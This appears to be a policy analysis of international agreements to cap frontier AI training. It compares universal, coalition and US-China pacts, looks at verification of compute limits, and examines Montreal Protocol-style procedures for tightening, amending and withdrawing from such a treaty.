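In an invented example, State A has 45 per cent of the world's frontier AI capability, State B has 35 per cent and all other states together have 20 per cent. Rules range in strictness from 0 (no limits) to 1 (a complete stop). Every state would accept rules of strictness 0.3. If the strictness were 0.6, State B would stay out but all the others would still join.

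A simple score multiplies strictness by the share of capability that the rules cover:

all states: 0.3 × 1.00 = 0.30

all except B: 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39

The smaller agreement scores higher, and would do so as long as its strictness was above about 0.46. This advantage may not last, because B's share could grow if its developers kept going while the others slowed down. Once B's share reached 50 per cent, the smaller agreement would score 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30, the same as the universal one.

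If one unregulated frontier developer is enough to cause disaster, an agreement's score should instead depend on how strictly it regulates the least regulated developer. The second agreement then scores zero because it doesn't regulate B's developers.

| Agreement | Score if benefits add up | Score if the least regulated developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Everyone except B at 0.6 | 0.39 | 0 |
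| Everyone joins, with B at 0.3 and the rest at 0.6 | 0.495 | 0.30 |
| A and B at 0.5, the smaller states outside | 0.40 | 0 |

The third row applies Gilligan's solution, which gives states different duties. This produces by far the best result if the benefits from each state add up, but it does no better than weak rules for everyone if the outcome depends on the least regulated developer.

A government may be unsure which scoring is right. If it puts the chance that a single developer is enough to cause disaster at *p*, the agreement without B has an expected score of 0.39 × (1 − *p*). This beats the 0.30 for the agreement with B only if *p* is below about 23 per cent, so even a fairly small risk of disaster from a single developer can favour bringing B in.

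This does not prove that weak universal rules are safe. If preventing a disaster required a strictness of at least 0.5, the universal agreement would also score zero. In the last row, the pact between A and B fails on the second scoring only because the smaller states have their own frontier developers. If they had none and could not acquire any, the pact would score 0.5, the best result in that column.

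### Three positions on membership

Supporters of universal membership point out that AI developers can move. If a treaty covered only some countries, a company could train its next model in one that had not joined, and anyone could download an open-weight model released there. A state with no AI industry today may still matter because it has cheap electricity and room for data centres. A universal treaty can still be deep, as the Chemical Weapons Convention shows. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* presents a model in which broad but shallow and short-lived agreements leave countries better off than narrow and deep ones.

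But that model concerns problems like climate change, where partial efforts add up. Downs and colleagues cite the Mediterranean Plan against pollution as a warning about seeking everyone's consent. Its drafters reached consensus by removing any meaningful limits on dumping, and pollution then increased.

A coalition of allies could write strict rules sooner. Its members would trust one another's courts, regulators and company records more than they trust China's, and they could punish a breach without first persuading the state that had committed it. They also control most of the supply chain for advanced chips, so they could sell chips to members and withhold them from outsiders, much as the Montreal Protocol restricts trade with non-parties. Pax Silica already brings many of the necessary countries together, though it sets no limits on AI.

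In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and for keeping the most advanced chips from China. But he also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Chip controls may give a coalition more time, but China's state-run Global Times called his proposals a Cold War playbook for AI, which suggests that the controls also make China less willing to cooperate.

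The third position is that the United States and China should agree first, because they have most of the frontier developers. Two governments can bargain over exact numbers more easily than 190 can, and each has a strong reason to watch the other. The 1987 missile treaty is a good precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a precise and far-reaching rule despite their opposed political systems. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) reports analysts' warnings that the race between the two could drive humanity "off a cliff".

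Under the *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which the Sinocism newsletter's author drafted with an AI model, senior officials would meet every quarter in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland, and working groups would continue between meetings. They would deal only with risks that neither country can handle alone, such as engineered pathogens and accidental nuclear escalation, and would later offer successful rules to other states. The plan assumes that the two countries need neither a common political system nor much trust. It can assume this partly because its commitments are shallow: warnings, joint research and limited understandings, which leave both sides free to compete over models and chips.

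A pact between two countries would also depend on others. The United States could not control the supply of advanced chips without Taiwan and the Netherlands, and neither would like to carry out rules it had no part in writing.

### How few states matter, and for how long

The United States and China matter most today, as supporters of a pact between them argue, but whether they still will in five years depends on how easily other countries can catch up. If the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, an estimate that MIRI's researchers cite, a country with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's present models in about two years (3^2.1 ≈ 10). It would still be behind the leader's newest models, but a treaty meant to prevent anyone from having a particular dangerous ability would need more members every year.

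The coalition's problem is that China is already close behind. In June 2026, David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", put the American lead at six to nine months (Fox Business, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). If the allies stopped development entirely and China continued at full speed, the most capable models would be outside the treaty within a year. The allies could extend that time by tightening chip controls, though Chinese developers have become good at working with fewer chips.

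Estimates of the lead are uncertain, and Sacks had reason to choose a low one because he was arguing against regulation. But the smaller the actual lead, the weaker the case for a coalition that excludes China.

### Could anyone see a breach?

Sacks, whom the Associated Press described in September as a top AI adviser to Trump, has made the best-known objection to agreeing limits on AI with China. He says China has already rejected a slowdown, and that the United States could not check whether it kept a promise. He contrasts this with Cold War nuclear arms control, telling Fox News, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify." He argues that American developers would obey the limits, Chinese developers would ignore them, and the United States would give away its lead.

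The former White House "AI czar" objects to binding limits. Before the Beijing summit in May, he said it was worthwhile to explore common interests with China and suggested that the two governments might agree on cyber standards, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. He also thinks people exaggerate the danger, saying "I think this is becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Someone who doubts that one developer could cause a disaster has little reason to accept even a small risk of Chinese cheating.

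In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) replies that an agreement can work without trust if it sets shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, accepts that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is also holding back. This answers the first half of Sacks's objection but not the second, because brakes are enforceable only if someone can tell when to apply them.

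How well outsiders could check compliance depends on what the treaty limits. A quick training run of 10^26 operations needs a data centre too large to hide easily. On 1,000 H100 chips, the same run would take about eight years, but one of 10^24 operations would take 29 days. Sacks is therefore largely right about low caps and about bans on research, which leaves few traces. He is much less convincing about a cap on the largest runs, though inspectors would still need access to the data centre or its records.

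The comparison with the Cold War also helps Sacks less than he suggests. The negotiators of 1972 limited launchers because satellites could see them but could not count the warheads inside Soviet missiles. The agreement was shallow, but fifteen years later both sides accepted inspectors on their territory.

The damage from cheating would depend on how quickly the other side found out. Suppose the United States stopped training larger models while it was six to nine months ahead, and China cheated at full speed from the first day. If American intelligence discovered this after three months, the United States could resume training while still three to six months ahead. If it took a year, the lead would be gone. A government that accepts Sacks's estimate of the lead should ask how many months detection would take, instead of rejecting all limits because detection might fail.

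China has the same doubts about the United States. Before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies. Each government would want inspectors in the other's data centres and would have to admit inspectors to its own in return. American officials may find Chinese inspectors at OpenAI and Anthropic harder to accept than the risk that China cheats.

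## Starting broad or small and tightening later

Governments can bring many countries into a loose agreement and add stricter rules later. Alternatively, a few willing countries can adopt strict rules first and admit others over time. Either way, the early members accept a procedure for changing the treaty before they know what changes it will bring.

### Framework conventions and their protocols

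A framework convention sets aims and institutions and leaves the detailed duties to later protocols. It usually obliges each party to take "measures" towards the treaty's aim without specifying how much each must do, and it creates a conference of the parties that meets regularly to negotiate the rest. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas think a framework convention for AI could keep the United States and its allies in one system with China and its partners, when the two groups might otherwise write separate treaties. It would also let governments wait for better evidence before fixing details that are hard to amend later.

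Joining a vague convention commits a government to little and lets it take part in negotiating the protocols. It can then refuse a protocol and still take part in later talks, as the United States did when it stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol. Protocols also tend to come late. Kyoto took effect in 2005, eleven years after the climate convention, and the Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms took effect in 2003, ten years after the biodiversity convention. Villalobos and Maas cite the lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that governments that need a framework convention are probably already deadlocked, so they should not expect to agree on protocols quickly.

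The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires each state that joins to accept at least two of its protocols, but the state may pick the two that restrict it least. One protocol bans weapons that injure people with fragments invisible to X-rays, which few armies wanted anyway. An AI convention could instead require every member to accept one specific protocol, such as one on reporting large training runs, and leave the others optional.

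Villalobos and Maas prefer a hybrid convention that would cover most AI issues but already contain specific duties, and a way of checking them, on matters where states agree. The Basel Convention of 1989 similarly regulated shipments of hazardous waste in detail but left liability for damage to a later protocol. Governments adopted that protocol in 1999, but it had still not taken effect 25 years later. To avoid such delays, Villalobos and Maas would list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and make access to markets or to some of AI's benefits depend on compliance.

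The difficulty is finding matters on which states agree in enough detail. Villalobos and Maas point to 2024 UN resolutions in which governments accepted that AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy", but that wording suits the vague part of a treaty. For the specific part, they suggest bans on highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead, that might pursue goals their developers did not intend, or that people could easily misuse. Governments are unlikely to agree to ban systems that plan far ahead now that American and Chinese companies sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own. They are more likely to agree on narrower duties. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

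### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone treaties are the best evidence for starting broad. The *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985; online copy from the Centre for International Law) is a framework convention that commits its parties to "appropriate measures" against activities that damage the ozone layer but does not limit any chemical. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987 and listed only eight chemicals: five CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers.

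The Montreal Protocol originally froze each country's use of five CFCs at its 1986 level. It then required cuts to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998, according to the UN Environment Programme's copy of the first version of *Article 2*. The last cut would happen automatically, so countries that wanted to slow down needed the support of two-thirds of the voting parties, representing two-thirds of consumption.

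In June 1990 the parties added ten more CFCs and two other chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). They also agreed to stop using CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Developed countries thus had to stop using CFCs more than two years before the original text would have required them to halve their use. In 2016 the parties added HFCs, which do little harm to ozone but warm the climate.

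The drafters also accommodated a planned economy. The Soviet Union's five-year plan included new CFC factories, so the protocol let a country add the output of unfinished factories to its 1986 baseline if its national legislation had provided for them before 1987. The country had to complete them by the end of 1990 and keep its consumption to 0.5 kilograms per person. These conditions were dates and quantities that other governments could check, so the drafters did not have to define a planned economy.

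Developing countries accepted controls on the same chemicals, but on a later timetable. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay each step by ten years, as long as it stayed below that limit. A country of 100 million people could use up to 30,000 tonnes a year during the delay. In 1990 the parties also set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Under the current text, UNEP's *Article 5*, a developing country that cannot comply because the promised money or technology did not arrive may notify the secretariat. The other parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until their next meeting has considered the case.

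Such delays would suit some AI duties better than others. A country without frontier developers could have several years to bring its data centres into a licensing system. But a ten-year exemption from a training cap would give foreign companies a good reason to train their models there.

Trade rules gave countries a reason to accept the later additions. Parties may not trade in the listed chemicals with outsiders, and under UNEP's *Article 4*, a party that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as an outsider for that chemical. A government that refuses an addition therefore loses some trade. This greatly reduces the usual weakness of framework conventions, which is that members can refuse additions without penalty.

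The parties may also exempt an outsider that meets the limits and reports its data. An AI treaty could offer the same exemption to any "territory" that complied, which would be another way to cover Taiwan's chip factories.

The Montreal Protocol's negotiators had two advantages that negotiators of an AI treaty would lack. CFCs, like nerve agents, are easier to list than AI models. The large chemical companies also expected to sell CFC substitutes, and stricter limits created a market for those substitutes. AI companies have no comparable product that would earn more under a cap on training.

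### Changing the rules by vote or by ratification

The parties to the Montreal Protocol use an "adjustment" to tighten the limits on a chemical they already control. They first try to reach consensus. If they fail, the current text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Centre for International Law, 1987) allows two-thirds of those voting to decide, as long as this includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The first version required the two-thirds to represent at least half of total consumption, which gave the largest users more power.

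An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice. The parties agreed one set of adjustments on 29 June 1990, and it took effect about eight months later, on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). They agreed another on 7 December 1995, and most of it took effect on 5 August 1996, also about eight months later, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

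Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs, was adopted in October 2016 and took effect in January 2019. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that 173 parties had ratified it by July 2026, compared with 197 for each earlier amendment.

Governments could accept binding votes on adjustments partly because they had already agreed to control the chemical, and a majority could change only how strict the controls were and how soon they applied. In practice the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, though a reluctant government bargains differently when it knows it could lose a vote.

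The Vienna Convention has another procedure for annexes, which may cover only scientific, technical and administrative matters. Two-thirds of the parties voting can change an annex to a protocol, and six months later the change binds every party that has not objected in writing. The whaling convention of 1946 gives its members a similar right to object. When they voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling, Norway objected, and it still hunts whales commercially without breaking the treaty.

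### A small group that admits others later

Many international organisations start with far fewer members than their founders eventually want, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom observe in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). They argue that this can be good strategy, because cooperation can end up deeper if the states keenest to cooperate set up the organisation and admit others in turn than if everyone joins at the start.

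A hypothetical example shows one way that starting small can keep rules strict. Suppose seven states each want a different level of strictness, from 1 to 7. If all seven write the treaty and decide by majority, the middle state prevails and the strictness is 4. If only the three strictest write it, the strictness is 6. If those three also require a three-quarters vote for any change, they can then admit the other four without the rules being loosened, because the five members that want looser rules have only 71 per cent of the votes.

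The European Union is a rough example of starting small. Six countries founded its predecessor in 1957, and later applicants have had to adopt nearly all of its existing law.

The example does not explain why a state that wants a strictness of 1 would join at 6. The state would have to lose something by staying out, such as access to a large market or to advanced chips. The three-quarters rule also suits AI poorly, because it would stop the strict founders from lowering a compute threshold as training methods improved. The founders could require a smaller majority for tightening than for loosening, but applicants would notice that the rules could easily become stricter after they joined and hardly ever looser.

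States that had no part in the drafting may refuse to join on principle. Villalobos and Maas mention the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention. Brazil stayed out of it until 2022 and India has never signed it, partly because neither had helped to negotiate it. Russia also refused to join and campaigned for a separate UN treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024.

The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group that restricts missile exports, is a more relevant warning for an AI coalition. The G7 countries set it up in 1987 and it has since grown to 35 members, but China applied in 2004 and has still not been admitted. An AI coalition would also have less time to add members. The European Community took sixteen years to admit its first new members, while Chinese AI developers may be only six to nine months behind American ones. Sequential admission, like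 negotiated entry, therefore makes most sense if the United States and China are both founders.

### Who may change an AI threshold

The speed of the procedure matters because training methods keep improving. MIRI's researchers assume that training efficiency triples each year. At that rate, in the eight months that Montreal's adjustments took, a developer could double what it achieves under the old limit. In the 26 months before the Kigali Amendment took effect, it could achieve about eleven times as much. Montreal's parties must also circulate proposals six months before they vote. An AI treaty would need to cut both this notice period and the time that adjustments take to a few weeks.

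| Who changes the threshold | Existing example | Usual delay after the decision | What a state that disagrees can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state, by ratifying | Kigali Amendment | Years | Stay out of the change |
| A majority, with a right to object | Vienna Convention annexes; whaling convention | Three to six months | Object in time and keep the old limit |
| A majority, binding everyone | Montreal adjustments | About eight months | Comply or leave the treaty |
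| An executive or technical body | European Commission, for the AI Act's threshold | About three months | Persuade the EU's Council or Parliament to object |

A fast procedure does not guarantee fast action, as the Commission's slowness to update its threshold shows.

A training cap would not work if states had a right to object to lower limits. If China objected to one, its developers could go on training at the old limit while American developers could not, and the reverse would be true if the United States objected. Requiring each state to ratify a lower limit would cause the same problem and take longer.

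Binding votes would avoid this, but the United States and China would both dislike them. Under the Montreal Protocol's present majorities, either could be outvoted. If drafters returned to the 1987 rule and counted computing power instead of CFCs, the result would depend on each country's share of the world's AI computing power. If the United States had 60 per cent and China had 20 per cent, no change could pass without American consent, while China could lose every vote.

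The treaty could require both countries to agree to every change. Each would probably find this easier to accept, but either could then keep an outdated threshold in place by doing nothing. The treaty could instead adapt the automatic cut in the 1987 protocol, so that the threshold fell by a fixed proportion each year unless both the United States and China voted to stop it. Neither could then block the planned tightening alone, and each would know the schedule before it signed. The parties would still need to vote on how to respond to sudden advances, and the threshold would eventually fall low enough to cover training runs too small for inspectors to find.

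A country's governance model affects how quickly it can carry out such a change. A Chinese ministry could order data centres to apply a new limit within days. In the United States, a federal appeals court ruled in 2006 that courts could not enforce certain decisions by the Montreal parties on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide. The judges thought that enforcing them would raise constitutional doubts about giving lawmaking power to an international body. Congress had avoided this problem for the main timetable by ordering the Environmental Protection Agency, in the Clean Air Act, to follow if the protocol's limits became stricter. Before the first vote under an AI treaty, other members should check that Congress has passed a similar law.

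### Ending the limits or leaving the treaty

Limits on AI may also need to be loosened if researchers learn to build powerful systems safely. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how a treaty could allow for this. The workshop paper assumes that the NATO countries and China have capped training computation and that some weaker states have not joined. Finke surveyed earlier arms and environmental treaties and found none that specifies when its purpose has been achieved and it should end. They mostly cover members that want to leave early.

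Finke compares possible conditions for raising the cap. An expiry date is easy to verify, but it does not measure the remaining risk, and developers could spend the final months preparing to expand. A long period without AI accidents is weak evidence, because models below the cap may be safe even if larger ones would not be. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause accidents on purpose. Progress in safety research would be a more accurate condition, but experts do not agree on how much progress is enough.

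Finke therefore recommends that governments adopt the cap first and settle the conditions for raising it later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. These conditions would need the parties' acceptance. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

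A government that wants the cap to end could therefore refuse to agree and wait for the fifth year. A cap that continued by default would favour governments that were behind in AI, and fewer governments might sign. Continuing by default is still probably safer, because governments can lift a cap that has lasted too long but cannot undo the training of a dangerous model.

Finke would also let a state withdraw after "extraordinary events" with four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which an outsider obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. The notice period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study Finke cites. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal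 clause.

Governments have generally decided for themselves which events are extraordinary. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing the threat of missiles from terrorists and hostile states. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty because of American hostility, and many members still do not accept that it has left.

Four months' notice is also shorter than the eight months that Montreal's adjustments took, so a state that lost a vote on a lower threshold could leave the treaty before the new limit applied to it. The Montreal Protocol makes a quick exit harder, because a party must stay for four years and then give a year's notice. According to Finke, no party has ever left. A long notice period would make an AI treaty's votes more effective, but governments would be more reluctant to accept binding votes if they could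 not leave quickly.

### Trusting a body that no rival controls

Drafters could give the decision to a council of experts, who might act faster than governments. The main objection is that the United States and China would have to trust a body that neither controls. Finke expects governments to disagree with such a council for understandable reasons. One government may worry more about mass unemployment and another about AI escaping control, and a government may be more or less cautious overall than the experts. A government that disagreed would regard the council's power as a loss of sovereignty and be less likely to join.

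The American campaign against the WTO's Appellate Body supports this objection. A technical council that ordered OpenAI to stop a training run would face at least as much anger in Washington.

The objection is much weaker if the experts only measure and propose. Under the Montreal Protocol, panels of scientists and engineers report on the ozone layer and on substitutes at least every four years, and governments decide what to do. A panel on AI could report far more often on how much computing power an AI system needs to gain a given ability, with American and Chinese members checking each other's tests. Its estimates would still depend on information that companies guard closely.

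Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a 41-member executive council can recommend changes to the lists of chemicals. A change takes effect unless a party objects within 90 days, in which case all the parties decide. An AI agreement could update a threshold in the same way, so that governments would not need to vote on routine changes.

For emergencies, the treaty could let a technical body suspend all training above a lower threshold for 60 days while governments decided whether to make the change permanent. The suspension would apply to both American and Chinese developers, so the leading country's lead would shrink only by the progress that developers training below the new threshold could make in two months. An American government with a lead of six to nine months might still find that too much to leave to a vote of experts. It could ask that the suspension require the consent of one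 American and one Chinese member, but then either government could tell its member to refuse.
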